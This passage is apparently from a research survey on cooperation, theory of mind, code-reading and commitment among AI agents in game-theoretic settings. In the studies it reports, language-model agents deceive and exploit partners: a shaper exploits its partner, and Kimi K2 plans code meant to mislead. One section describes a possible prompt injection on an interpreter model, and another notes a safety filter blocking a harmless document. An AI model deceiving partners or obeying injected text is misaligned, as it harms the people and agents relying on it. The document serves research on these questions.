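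Most scores were high, between 62% and 99%. The exception was answer agreement on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, where the models often gave different answers but still rated each other as highly similar. Their ratings depended more on which model was judging than on the test or the model being judged. This suggests the ratings are inaccurate, because an accurate judge should give different scores to partners that differ. The ratings fell when models saw only the answers, without the reasoning.

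The models then played each other with these scores. The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation they achieved, where 0% is the payoff from mutual defection and 100% is the payoff from mutual cooperation.

| Source of the score | Answer agreement | Models' own ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Decision theory questions | 43% | 55% |
| Personality test | 71% | 63% |
| Moral choices | 73% | 73% |
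| Humanity's Last Exam | 2% | 62% |

On the hard exam, the models overestimated how alike they were, which raised the gain from almost nothing to 62%. In the best version, models rated each other's reasoning on the personality test without seeing the answers, and the gain reached 80%, about the same as with contracts in CoopEval.

These averages don't show who benefited. In this game, each decision to cooperate lowers the player's own payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 2, so it raises the average payoff by the same amount whether or not the partner also cooperates. A result of 62% therefore means that the models cooperated 62% of the time, but they may have done so some of the time with partners that defected.

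### Can a false belief in likeness last?

Low agreement on an exam doesn't prove that two models will act differently in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Gemini and DeepSeek could disagree on every mathematics question and still both cooperate when they receive a score of 90%. The score helps make itself accurate by leading both to the same move. But if Gemini defected instead, DeepSeek would still cooperate, because its score would be the same. Their moves match, but neither depends on the other, so a model would still be wrong to believe that its partner would follow a switch to defection.

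Two agents that share this mistaken belief can keep cooperating, as in the Google team's subjective embedded equilibrium. But the belief isn't stable once some agents exploit it.

Suppose the members of a population are paired at random to play the swap. A fraction x are believers, which cooperate with any partner that seems similar to them, and believers always seem similar to each other. The rest are exploiters, which always defect and seem similar to a believer with probability m. A believer gets 2 when paired with another believer and loses 1 when paired with an exploiter that seems similar, so it averages 2x − m(1 − x). An exploiter gets 3 when paired with a believer it fools, so it averages 3mx.

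If every exploiter passes, exploiters earn 1 more than believers, whatever the mix. Under any process that favours higher earners, such as the replicator dynamics in earlier sections, the believers disappear. If exploiters sometimes fail to pass, believers do better as long as

x > m / (2(1 − m)).

| Chance that an exploiter passes as similar | Share of believers needed |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | more than 1/8 |
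| 0.5 | more than 1/2 |
| 2/3 or higher | impossible |

Cooperation based on likeness can therefore survive some errors, as long as the judgement of likeness excludes enough defectors. Ratings that depend mainly on which agent is judging can't do this, because defectors score about the same as everyone else. An agent that wrongly rates a defector as similar to itself could correct the rating after seeing it defect. But a language model that starts each deal in a new conversation has no record of the last one unless its operator keeps one.

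An exploiter doesn't need to fake similarity, either. GPT-5.4 mini, like the other four models in Kundu and colleagues' tests, got high similarity scores on moral choices and personality, but it defected whatever score it received. A partner that trusted such a score and cooperated would get 0 in their game, while GPT-5.4 mini would get 3. Its answers to the moral questions may have been sincere, but they didn't show how it would play.

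## Does modelling the other agent help, and does it depend on modelling oneself?

An agent can often learn more by modelling its partner directly, using theory of mind, than by relying on similarity scores. For example, a partner that had watched GPT-5.4 mini play a few rounds would have learned that it defects regardless of its similarity scores.

### Orders of theory of mind

Suppose two agents walk towards each other down a corridor. Boxes line one wall, so each agent can either walk straight on or step aside towards the other wall. They pass if exactly one steps aside; otherwise they collide.

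A zero-order agent doesn't model the other agent and walks straight on. A first-order agent assumes the other is zero-order, predicts that it will walk straight on, and steps aside. A second-order agent assumes the other is first-order, predicts that it will step aside, and walks straight on. When two first-order agents meet, each predicts that the other will walk straight on, so both step aside and collide.

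| | Zero-order | First-order | Second-order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-order | collide | pass | collide |
| First-order | pass | collide | pass |
| Second-order | collide | pass | collide |

A first-order agent doesn't need a model of itself, because it is predicting an agent that ignores it. A second-order agent needs one because it has to represent how the other agent sees it. It expects the other agent to step aside because that agent wrongly takes it for a zero-order agent. Knowing how it really decides wouldn't improve this prediction, which depends on how the other agent sees it.

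### Mismatched depths

Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*, tested pairs of agents built on Llama 3.3 70B. Each agent predicted its partner's move at a fixed order, then chose its own. The agents shared the same reward in all four tasks:

- In a choosing game, the agents picked A or B for 15 rounds and each earned 5 points whenever their choices differed.
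- In two grid games, each agent had to reach its own square without blocking the other. The second grid was so narrow that one agent had to move away from its goal first.
- In a version of the video game *Overcooked*, they cooked and delivered onion soup in a small kitchen.

Mu and colleagues call two agents aligned if their orders differ by exactly one, as they do in the pairs that pass in the corridor. The table shows the range of average results. Pairs that failed a timed task count as taking the maximum number of steps.

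| Task | Aligned pairs | Other pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing game, seeing only the last move (points out of 75) | 75 | 0 |
| Choosing game, seeing counts of past moves (points out of 75) | 75 | 0–22 |
| First grid (steps, maximum 30) | 6 | 23–30 |
| Second grid (steps, maximum 30) | 7–8 | 30 |
| *Overcooked* (steps, maximum 100) | 44–51 | 84–100 |

The choosing game exaggerates the contrast because Mu and colleagues started every run from a failed round to rule out lucky starts. Even so, two agents choosing by coin toss would average 37.5 points, more than any misaligned pair scored.

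The researchers then built an agent that estimates its partner's order. It keeps three models of the partner, one for each order from zero to two, and counts each model's wrong predictions of the partner's moves. One version of the agent always uses the model with the fewest errors. The other picks a model at random, but is less likely to pick one that has made more errors. With partners of a fixed order, both versions averaged between 70 and 75 points in the choosing game and did about as well as aligned pairs in the other tasks.

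But two copies of the first version scored 0 in the choosing game, because neither allows for the other revising its guess at the same time. In the corridor, for example, both start by assuming that the other is zero-order, so both step aside and collide. Both then conclude that the other is first-order, so both walk on and collide again. Two copies of the random version scored 68 and 64 in the two forms of the game, because chance soon leads them to act differently. Sinishaw and colleagues' identical models also had trouble taking different roles.

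An explicit model of the partner isn't always needed. Mu and colleagues also tested different kinds of agent with unfamiliar partners in *Overcooked*. The two adaptive versions took 48 and 49 steps on average, compared with 56 to 65 for agents with a fixed order and 54 for a simple planning program. But an agent trained by trial and error with a population of partners also took 49 steps, and the adaptive agents mostly classified it as zero-order.

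Depth mattered less when Mu and colleagues added a third option to the choosing game and made the model's answers more random. Misaligned pairs then scored between 35 and 66 points and aligned pairs between 47 and 74. Pure guessing would earn 50. The researchers made both changes at once, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed, but it makes sense that a third option would make depth matter less, because two of the three choices work against any move.

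### How well language models read a partner

Second-order reasoning may be close to the limit of what language models do reliably. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that many test questions labelled as higher-order have shortcuts that require less depth of reasoning. On questions without these shortcuts, four leading models answering directly averaged 73.5% on first-order questions and 20% on fourth-order ones. People struggled too. Models may also fail to use what they can work out. In *EnactToM* (2026), several models did much better at answering questions about what a partner knew than at completing joint tasks that depended on that knowledge.

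An agent's own interests can distort its picture of its partner. *Mind or Message?* (2026) describes 160 negotiations in which language models almost always reached agreement but lost 20.5% of the value they could have shared. In 76.6% of deals, they missed an issue on which both sides wanted exactly the same thing. When the researchers kept the transcripts fixed and changed only the stake of the model reading them, its estimate of its partner's preferences changed too.

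Good predictions don't require a self-model. *Predicting Decisions of AI Agents from Limited Interaction through Text-Tabular Modeling* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) tested a statistical program that predicted whether unfamiliar agents would accept an offer. Students had built the 91 agents on Gemini 2.5 Flash or its lighter version. The program used 16 earlier games by each agent, along with records of 13 other models. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, its best versions scored 0.83 in games about dividing money and 0.85 in games about a price. Gemini 2.5 Flash, given the same 16 games, scored 0.77 and 0.79. One input to the program came from a small language model that processed the dialogue, but the program still scored 0.79 and 0.80 without that input.

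Gemini was predicting agents built on itself or a closely related model, and it still did worse than a program that has no representation of itself, though the program had many more records. Ackerman's story game also suggests that modelling another agent doesn't depend on modelling oneself, since models there tracked what a teammate knew much better than what they knew themselves.

### The Bayesian Reciprocator

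The agents so far mostly predict moves. Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, designed an agent that infers what its partner values. In its simplest setting, the Bayesian Reciprocator considers three types of partner. A selfish one counts only its own payoff, an altruistic one counts everyone's equally, and the third is another Reciprocator. It then chooses the action with the highest value of

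own payoff + (probability that the partner is a Reciprocator) × partner's payoff.

In the swap, sending the object lowers the agent's payoff by 1 and raises its partner's by 3. The Reciprocator therefore sends if it thinks the probability that its partner is also a Reciprocator is above 1/3. Its initial estimate is 1/2, so it starts by cooperating. The embedded agents had the same threshold for the probability that a partner was a copy. However, they treat their own choice as evidence, while the Reciprocator cares about its partner's payoff to the extent that it expects the partner to care about the Reciprocator's.

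Suppose Alice and Bob take turns deciding whether to give, at the same cost and benefit, and 5% of moves are mistakes. Bob initially thinks there is a 50% chance that Alice is a Reciprocator and a 25% chance that she is each of the other two types. If Alice moves first and keeps, Bob concludes that she is probably selfish. He now puts the chance that she is a Reciprocator at 9%, so he keeps too.

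Now suppose Bob moves first and keeps by mistake, and then Alice keeps. A Reciprocator in Alice's position would think Bob was probably selfish and would keep too. Her move is what Bob should expect from a Reciprocator, so his belief that she is one rises to 66%. He gives on his next turn, and cooperation can recover.

Bob can tell justified retaliation from selfishness only because he represents Alice's mistaken picture of him. He also has to represent his own values to judge whether Alice shares them. The design includes both kinds of self-model, and the model of his own values is always correct. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues didn't test what would happen if it were wrong, but an agent that misjudged its own values would presumably look for the wrong partners.

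The design also has to avoid an endless chain of beliefs about beliefs. Each Reciprocator assumes that its partner has seen the same events, and replaces the chain with a single set of beliefs by working out what an outside observer of those events would believe about both of them.

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues put the Reciprocator into simulated populations in which agents tend to copy the types that earn more. The agents faced a new game each time, with random costs and benefits, so a fixed rule such as tit-for-tat had no earlier move from the same game to copy. Selfish agents did best when each pair met only once or twice in private. With three or more meetings, the Reciprocator became the most common type. With nine meetings, it stayed ahead of selfish agents as long as fewer than 30% of moves were mistakes.

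In the ordinary repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the Reciprocator also beat tit-for-tat and several more forgiving strategies under most conditions. Cooperation among those simpler strategies broke down when more than 10% of moves were mistakes, while the Reciprocator could tolerate two to three times as many. It treats a single defection by a trusted partner as a likely accident, but is less likely to excuse one by a new partner.

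The Reciprocator tolerated mistakes in agents' moves much better than mistakes in what they saw. In games where strangers met once but others could watch, it survived with more than 20% of moves going wrong, but selfish agents took over when 7.5% of observations were wrong. An agent that misperceives an event misjudges its partner. It also misjudges what its partner thinks of it, because it assumes that they both saw the same thing.

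Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues argue that nobody can fake being a Reciprocator without behaving like one. But the selfish agents in their varied games take the best immediate payoff and never cooperate to win trust. A more patient selfish agent could cooperate while the stakes were low and defect when they were high. The Reciprocator would detect the change, but only after the high-stakes defection.

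### How extortion can turn into cooperation

Weis and colleagues trained small neural networks to earn as much as they could over 100 rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma, without giving them any rule about valuing a partner's payoff. Half of each network's games were against another learning network, and half against simple strategies with randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating. The networks had to infer what kind of partner they faced from its moves.

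Networks trained this way ended up cooperating with each other. To find out why, Weis and colleagues separated the process into steps.

1. They trained a network only against the varied simple strategies. It learned to identify its partner's strategy during a game and switch to the best reply.
2. They froze this network and trained a new one against it. The new network learned to extort it, which means making cooperation the frozen network's best reply while taking most of the gain.
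3. They trained two extorting networks against each other. Each one's pressure pushed the other to cooperate more, first within games and then through changes to their weights.

For example, suppose that in the swap an extorter sends its object 60% of the time after its partner sends, and never after its partner keeps. Each time the partner sends, it loses 1 but gets back 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 on average in the next round. The partner does best by always sending, which earns it 0.8 per round, while the extorter earns 3 − 0.6 = 2.4.

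If both agents follow this rule, cooperation dies out, because each reciprocates only 60% of the other's cooperative moves. But each can now gain by cooperating more often, since it loses 1 each time and gets back 1.8 on average. As both learn to do so, that return rises, up to 3 when the partner always reciprocates. The networks' strategies were more complicated, but the incentive is the same. An agent that adapts to its partner is easy to extort, but when both adapt, both have a reason to offer more.

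The varied partners are essential, because networks that trained only with other learners ended up defecting. So did networks that received their partner's strategy, or a signal that the partner was another learner, at the start of each game. These networks didn't need to work out what kind of partner they had during the game, so they lost the responsiveness that gave others an incentive to cooperate.

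One of the two training methods gave the networks a self-model, as in the approximate embedded agents described earlier. The other, a standard form of reinforcement learning, only adjusted a network towards actions that brought higher rewards. Both led to cooperation in the mixed population, so self-prediction wasn't necessary there. In the third step, though, some pairs trained by the standard method later went back to defecting. Weis and colleagues attribute this to unstable training, and the methods differ in too many ways to conclude that the self-model made cooperation more stable.

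### When only one agent models the other

Extortion led to cooperation because both agents could do it. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) tested what happens when only one can. They trained two copies of a small language model, Gemma 2 2B, on repeated games. One copy updated its weights after every 20 rounds and treated its partner as a fixed part of the environment. The other, the "shaper", updated only once for every five of its partner's updates and saw a running count of past outcomes, so it could learn how its moves changed its partner.

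In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two ordinary learners defected and earned 1 each per round. A shaper earned 3.96 while its partner earned 0.10, less than the 1 it would have earned from mutual defection. The shaper cooperated often at first, then gradually less, while its partner kept cooperating.

The same method helped both players in a stag hunt, where hunting a stag together gives the highest payoff but hunting a hare is safe. Ordinary learners usually hunted hares and averaged 1.30, whereas a shaper and its partner earned 3.96 each. The shaper was still pursuing its own payoff, but in this game it needed its partner to get the highest one. These results come from one small model choosing between two moves, and agents that can talk might be harder or easier to shape.

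Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2024), in *ℵ-IPOMDP*, show how an agent can use a deeper model of its partner to deceive that partner. A sender receives one unit of money in each of 12 rounds and offers the receiver a share. If the receiver refuses, neither gets anything. The receiver is first-order in the terms used above, and believes that the sender either makes random offers or starts low and raises its offer after a refusal. Refusing makes sense against the second kind of sender but can't influence a random one.

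A second-order sender represents these beliefs about itself and exploits them. It opens with a generous offer, which the simple rule would rarely make, so the receiver decides that the sender is random and accepts whatever comes next. The sender then cuts its offers sharply and keeps 40% to 70% more than the receiver expects.

The deceiver and its victim are one order apart, the gap that worked best in Mu and colleagues' tasks. The deeper agent uses its better predictions to get out of the other's way when both want the same outcome, but it can use them to take more for itself when their interests conflict. Tests with shared rewards therefore measure whether an agent can anticipate its partner. This skill should carry over to other games, but the benefit to the partner may not.

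Memory also affects whether an agent models others. *Readable Minds* (Lin and Hou, 2026) tested language models in long sessions of poker. Only the players with lasting memory built up models of their opponents, which they then used to deceive those opponents.

*AVCORP* (2026) argues that an agent trying to detect deception must model how the deceiver models it, and that this leads to an arms race, with each modelling the other more deeply. Alon and colleagues offer a way to resist deception without joining that race. Their receiver mistakes a deceptive sender for a random one because a random sender is equally likely to make any particular sequence of offers, so a run of low offers never counts against the belief that the sender is random. But a random sender would also make some high offers. The receiver can notice this mismatch without understanding what the sender is doing, and start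 refusing offers even when refusing leaves it worse off. In simulations, the threat of refusal led to more equal shares. Mismatches can also appear when nobody is deceiving the agent, and an agent that is too sensitive to them will refuse good offers from honest partners whose behaviour it merely failed to predict.

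## What do language models do when shown each other's code or strategy?

An agent that can read its partner's strategy doesn't have to infer it from the partner's moves. The theory of program equilibrium covers programs that read each other without error, but people have found such programs hard to write. Language models learn from both code and prose, so they can read a strategy in either form, though they sometimes misread it.

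### Tournaments between hand-written programs

In 2013, AlexMennen, a member of the discussion site LessWrong, ran a tournament in which programs played a Prisoner's Dilemma once against each opponent. Each program received its opponent's source code and had ten seconds to choose a move. According to *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results*, the top three of the 21 entries ignored the opponent's code and chose at random. The winner was biased towards defecting.

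Luck helped these three programs, which came third, sixth and seventh on average when a reader ran the tournament another 100 times. The two that moved ahead of them did examine their opponents, but they hardly ever cooperated. The new leader cooperated only with the three entries that always cooperate. Against every other entry, it waited nine seconds and then defected, so that an opponent trying to simulate it might run out of time. The runner-up's author had designed it to mimic suitable opponents, but it defected every time in the original tournament.

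Many attempts at analysis failed for mundane reasons. One program crashed whenever it simulated an opponent that ran its own code. Another searched for words such as "eval" and "thread", and came last. One entrant noticed that their program cooperated with DefectBot and defected against itself, but didn't change it. Simulation was also unreliable against programs that used randomness, because an opponent that cooperates in one simulation may defect in the real game.

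A second tournament, in 2014, let programs run their opponents but not see their code, and each pair played 100 rounds. In 963 of 1,000 repeats, the same three of the eleven entries tied for first after cooperating with each other throughout the final. These three used simulations to find out whether an opponent would punish defection, and generally cooperated if it would. But repeated play gave them a reason to cooperate that the 2013 programs lacked, so simulation may not fully explain their cooperation.

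### Can language models predict what a program will do?

*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested 12 language models on 239 programs that people had written for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The models had to predict whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The researchers then ran each program to get the right answer.

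Names such as "TitForTat" could reveal the answer, so in a second version of the test the researchers removed the comments and replaced the strategy names. In a third, they scrambled almost every name in the code. The table shows the accuracy of four models when they could reason before answering.

| Model | Original code | Strategy names hidden | All names scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
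| DeepSeek-V3 | 86.3% | 87.6% | 81.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.1% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| Mistral Small | 79.7% | 80.1% | 73.9% |

The small drop in the last column suggests that the models mostly followed the logic of the code. Reasoning before answering helped the weaker models a great deal. When Mistral Small had to answer at once, it got only 40.2% right on the original code, which is worse than tossing a coin. Like the simulators of 2013, the models had more trouble with programs that make random choices.

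These models date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones would probably do better. A bigger limitation is that the right answer to the test question is "yes" for both tit-for-tat and CooperateBot, since both cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. A player choosing its own move needs to tell them apart, because it can safely exploit only CooperateBot. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner hope that agents will reciprocate when they recognise conditionally cooperative code, but their test doesn't measure whether models can recognise it.

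### What a model writes when its opponent can read it

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had copies of Kimi K2, a Chinese model with public weights, write programs to play against each other. Each match had ten stages. At each stage, each copy saw its opponent's program from the previous stage and the results so far, wrote a plan in English, and turned it into a Python program. The two programs then played ten rounds, and each could read the other's current code while running.

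All the copies were told to maximise their own score. Some were also told to be as cooperative as possible and to avoid deception, others were told they could mislead their opponents, including through the way they wrote their code, and a third group had no further instructions. All the copies played the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, in which two players move around a small grid collecting red and blue coins. A player earns 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the opponent's colour, the opponent loses 2.

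Another model, GPT-4o, judged how each new program responded to the opponent's last one. The cooperative agents mostly wrote defences against exploitation and sometimes copied their opponent's logic. The deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents most often, and only they regularly wrote code intended to mislead. The agents with no further instructions mixed defence and exploitation.

All three types generally scored highest against cooperative agents, but the deceptive agents didn't score much higher than their opponents. To see which types would spread, the researchers ran replicator dynamics on the average scores. In the Coin Game, the agents with no further instructions took over from every starting mix. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of only cooperative agents and a population of only deceptive agents were both stable, so the outcome depended on the starting mix.

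The programs also largely stopped reading each other's code. Their use of it peaked in the first stage and then fell sharply. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs became simpler and settled on variants of tit-for-tat, which need only the record of past moves. Much of the cooperation therefore probably came from repeated play, as it did in 2014. The experiment doesn't show how Kimi K2's programs would do if they swapped code and played only once.

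In a smaller experiment, DeepSeek-V3 was asked to write programs that would cooperate with opponents whose code seemed similar. Two copies wrote their programs independently, and the programs then played 20 rounds. Over ten such games, they cooperated in 85.5% of moves, and after a round of mutual cooperation they cooperated again 305 times out of 306. CliqueBot would have defected against any program that wasn't identical to it. However, the prompt also suggested cooperating at first and falling back on tit-for-tat when the analysis was inconclusive, and two programs that did only this would cooperate every time without recognising any similarity in each other's code.

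### Writing a reply to a partner's code

Lin and colleagues use a language model, o4-mini, as what they call an approximate interpreter. It reads the partner's program and works out what the program is likely to do, without proving anything about it. It then writes the best reply it can find. The researchers run this reply against the partner's program, report the score and any errors to the model, and have it revise the code. The other agent then does the same in return.

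One reason to prefer code to neural networks is that weights describe behaviour poorly. Rearranging a network's internal units, along with their connections, changes the list of weights but not what the network does. An agent reading the weights would have to recognise that many different lists describe the same policy.

With this method, the agents reached the best outcome within a single update in three simple games where both receive the same payoff. In one of these games, each agent gets 11 if both choose their first action, but loses 30 if one chooses the first and the other the second. The agents did much less well at gathering food on a grid, where both had to be next to an item to collect it. Some attempts came close to the best possible score, but the average varied widely and fell towards the end, and some programs crashed.

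None of these games gives an agent a reason to exploit its partner, and Lin and colleagues recommend sharing code this way only where agents have no incentive to deceive, or where one developer trains both sides. The method would also fail in the swap. The language model reads the partner's code while writing its own program, but the finished program doesn't read any code. If the partner's program doesn't either, its move is fixed, so the best reply is to defect.

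### Strategies written in prose

If a language model will interpret the code anyway, the players might as well write their strategies in ordinary language. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, tested this with nine strategy documents totaling about 500 words. In each round, one player is the "dictator" and can either split $60 equally or take all of it. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads both players' documents and decides what the dictator's strategy requires. Each strategy plays both roles against every other strategy and against a copy of itself.

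Glass assumes that extra money matters less to a player who already has some, and values an amount v at ln(1 + v). Sharing then lowers the dictator's payoff by 0.68 and raises the recipient's by 3.43. Over both roles, each player gets 6.87 if both share and 4.11 if both take. If only one takes, that player gets 7.55 and the other gets 3.43. The two rounds together are therefore a Prisoner's Dilemma. If value were proportional to the amount of money, sharing would only move $30 from one player to the other, and mutual sharing would leave neither player better off than mutual taking.

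The middle columns of the table show how many of the nine documents each strategy shared with and how many shared with it. The nine include a copy of the strategy itself.

| Strategy | Shares with | Gave to | Received from | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror | those who would share with it | 8 | 8 | 59.06 |
| Cooperation coalition | cooperators who don't share with selfish players | 3 | 7 | 59.01 |
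| Chivalry | those who would share with someone who always shares | 5 | 7 | 57.65 |
| Conditional cooperator | those with similar norms of reciprocity | 7 | 7 | 56.30 |
| Anti-exploiter | those who seem kind or cooperative | 8 | 7 | 55.62 |
| Universalizability | those whose copies would share with each other | 8 | 7 | 55.62 |
| Intelligence | those whose choice depends on the recipient in a complex way | 7 | 6 | 52.86 |
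| Generous | everyone | 9 | 5 | 48.08 |
| Selfish | no one | 0 | 1 | 40.43 |

Conditional strategies took the first seven places, but they didn't all cooperate with each other. The coalition takes from Generous because Generous rewards selfish players. Chivalry treats each player as that player would treat Generous, so it takes from the coalition, and the coalition takes from it. Glass suggests that first contact between two civilisations could fail in the same way, with each side punishing the other over a small difference in a moral code they mostly share.

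This dispute also affects which strategies would spread. Glass simulated populations in which higher-scoring strategies become more common, with strong selection and 2,000 random starting mixes. About 80% of the populations ended up with equal shares of Mirror, the coalition and Conditional cooperator, and almost no Generous players. In the other 20%, Chivalry nearly eliminated the coalition and Generous survived. In both cases, almost everyone shared with everyone else. But the ranking depends on these nine documents, because someone could always write a strategy that recognises Mirror and takes only from it.

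### How the interpreter recognises a cooperator

None of the documents contains code for recognising the others. Glass prints the interpreter's reasoning for a round in which Mirror is the dictator and Universalizability the recipient. Mirror shares if Universalizability would share with it, and Universalizability would share if copies of Mirror would share with each other. Each copy shares if the other would.

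The rules don't determine what two copies of Mirror will do, because they could consistently both share or both take. FairBot has a similar circularity, but Löb's theorem settles what it does. For Mirror, Claude judged that the copies would share, comparing the strategy to tit-for-tat and calling it "cooperative in nature". Glass defends this as what the author probably intended, but recognises that the choice comes from the interpreter and not from the strategy. Mirror's success therefore depends on the interpreter assuming that it is meant to cooperate.

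Other current models read the documents in much the same way. GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with Claude Opus 4.6 on 79 of the 81 decisions, and Claude Fable 5 agreed with Opus on 78. The disagreements were about borderline cases, such as whether Anti-exploiter is too generous to selfish players. Fable's safety filters blocked eight rounds involving Chivalry's harmless document, apparently misclassifying it as a cybersecurity threat, so an older Claude model decided those rounds. An agent can therefore be honest about its strategy and still have a partner that can't read it.

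A recipient could also try to manipulate Claude, the interpreter, through prompt injection. Claude reads both players' documents in the same prompt, so the recipient's could include a line ordering it to answer "share". The prompt instructs Claude to follow only the dictator's strategy, and Glass's example presents the recipient's text as numbered lines of data, which may help. Glass didn't test whether an attack would work. The tournament's rules forbid secret handshakes, which are marks that serve only to identify allied documents.

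A document can also profit from lenient readers without tricking them. The coalition took from four strategies that shared with it. One of them, Universalizability, checks only whether copies of the recipient would share with each other. The coalition passes this test, and so would a document that shared with its own copies and took from everyone else.

### What a published strategy is worth

Mirror needs an accurate copy of its own text so that the interpreter can put that text in the recipient's place. Glass argues that the game requires no richer self-awareness than this. But the copy is accurate only because the document is the whole player. Nothing else determines whether the player shares, so the document can't misdescribe the player's behaviour. The closest thing to an error is a disagreement between interpreters. When Glass compared each of the other two models with Claude Opus 4.6,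 they disagreed on 2% to 4% of decisions.

If an AI company published Mirror's text as its agent's strategy, the agent's neural network would still make the decisions, and the text would only be a claim about that network. Glass's results show how other agents might respond to the claim, but not whether the claim would be true. Glass accepts that outside the game, a partner would have to examine the agent's behaviour and internal workings, and that the agent might be trying to look good under those tests.

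Code has the same advantage as Glass's documents if someone runs it. In the 2013 tournament, an entrant could fool an opponent about what a program would do, but the program still did what its code specified. Kimi K2's programs were binding in the same way, but only for one stage. The model planned its next program after reading the opponent's last one, which was by then a record of past behaviour because the opponent was about to replace it. These replacements often made substantive changes, since GPT-4o judged that only 9.9% of programs after the first stage showed no reaction to the opponent's previous program.

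The same experiment includes one direct comparison between a model's description of its strategy and the code it then wrote. In a Coin Game, a deceptive copy of Kimi K2 detected that its opponent always followed a simple greedy rule. Its plan was to predict the opponent's next step and hide the prediction behind a decoy function and comments describing the program as a slightly improved greedy rule. The finished program does predict the opponent's step, but it has no decoy or comments, so anyone who reads it can see the calculation. The coding instructions forbade comments, which explains part of the difference.

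This is a single example, picked by the researchers because it was interesting, but it raises a doubt about their figures on deception. GPT-4o saw the English plan as well as the code when it judged whether a program was meant to mislead, so it may have counted some deceptions that the model planned but never carried out. Lin and colleagues' crashed programs are a simpler case of code not doing what the model intended, since o4-mini presumably expected them to run.

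A published strategy can be worth relying on without being very accurate. Suppose an agent in the swap can read its partner's binding code, and publishes a promise to send its object if that code sends. If the agent keeps such promises with probability r, the partner earns 3r − 1 on average by submitting code that sends, and 0 by submitting code that keeps its object. Sending is therefore better for the partner if r is more than 1/3. But once the partner has submitted code that sends, the agent gets 2 by keeping the promise and 3 by breaking it, so the partner needs some reason beyond the wording of the promise to think that r is high.

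The agent's owner could guarantee that the agent follows its published strategy by letting the published text or program make the decision, as the tournaments do, but the agent couldn't then respond to anything its author hadn't foreseen. Otherwise, someone has to measure r. A researcher could ask a model to write down its strategy, have it play without seeing what it wrote, and count how often the two agree. None of these studies did this. The tests of self-prediction described earlier suggest that the written strategy would tend to make the model look better than its play does.

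## When does being readable harm the agents themselves?

An agent can follow its published strategy and still leave an honest reader worse off. In the swap, reading a partner's fixed move doesn't change the reader's best reply, which is to keep the object either way. In other games, the best reply depends on the partner's move, so an agent can influence a reader's choice by showing its own move first.

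In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and each can yield or dare.

| Own payoff, partner's payoff | Partner yields | Partner dares |
|---|---|---|
| Yield | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
| Dare | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

An agent does best by daring if its partner yields and by yielding if its partner dares. So the game has two equilibria in which one agent dares and the other yields, and each agent prefers the one in which it dares. In a third equilibrium, each agent dares half the time, so they crash a quarter of the time and each averages a payoff of 1.5.

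Suppose one agent publishes a binding program that always dares, and the other reads it before moving. The reader's best reply is to yield, so it gets 1 and the committed agent gets 3. Although the reader predicted its partner perfectly, it does worse than the 1.5 it would average if neither agent could read or commit.

An agent can also steer a reader without threatening it. *Strategic disclosure and epistemic manipulation in extensive games* (2026) describes a cautious player that judges each move by the worst result that could follow. Its partner truthfully reveals how it would respond to one of those moves, which rules out that move's worst result. The cautious player then makes that move, and its partner gets a payoff of 3 instead of 2.

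### Commitment races

If both agents in Chicken bind themselves to dare before reading each other, both get 0. Suppose each must decide whether to commit or wait, without knowing what the other has decided. An agent that waits will yield to a committed partner, and if both wait, they play the equilibrium that averages 1.5 each. Committing earns 3 if the partner waits and 0 if the partner commits, while waiting earns 1.5 if the partner waits and 1 if the partner commits. In the symmetric equilibrium, each agent commits 60% of the time. They crash 40% of the time and average only 1.2 each, so both are worse off than if neither could visibly commit.

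In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) argues that agents that choose purely by expected consequences could harm themselves badly by committing too early. Such agents are "bullies" because they threaten anyone likely to give in, and "cowards" because they give in to credible threats, whatever happened before. The order of commitments depends on what each agent has learned rather than on clock time, so an agent that works out early that its partner will commit can lose the race before the partner acts. Both agents would benefit from learning more before they commit, but each has a reason to commit while it still knows little. Kokotajlo isn't certain that this is a big problem, but thinks AI systems could make drastic commitments more easily than people, by altering their code.

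Accurate self-knowledge can make the race to commit first worse. If an agent correctly predicts that it will yield once it sees another agent's commitment, it has a reason to commit before it looks.

An agent could also refuse to look at the other agent. *Bayesian Elicitation* (2019) studies games in which one player sends a message and the other chooses between two actions. It proves that a receiver who can arrange to see less does as well as one who can commit to a response. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* similarly proposed that a superintelligent AI could avoid simulating the other side until it had made its own commitment, but its author later reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument. In Chicken, refusing to look protects an agent from being steered, but two agents that both drive straight without looking still crash.

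A more promising reply is that commitments can be conditional. For example, if both agents run a program like CliqueBot that yields to an exact copy of itself and dares against anyone else, they get 2 each. An agent that switches to a different program gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch.

But the agents could write equally stable programs that give one of them 3 and the other 1. If each writes a program for a different deal, neither recognises the other's and both dare. Even agents that want to be fair can have this problem. Suppose two agents are dividing 90 hours of computer time, and one of them can use at most 45. The Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of their gains, gives them 45 hours each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each agent the same fraction of the most it could gain, so the agent with limited needs gets 30 hours and the other gets 60.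 If the agent with limited needs insists on the Nash solution and the other insists on the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, they demand 105 hours in total. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that have each committed to punishing unfair demands and that go to war over this difference.

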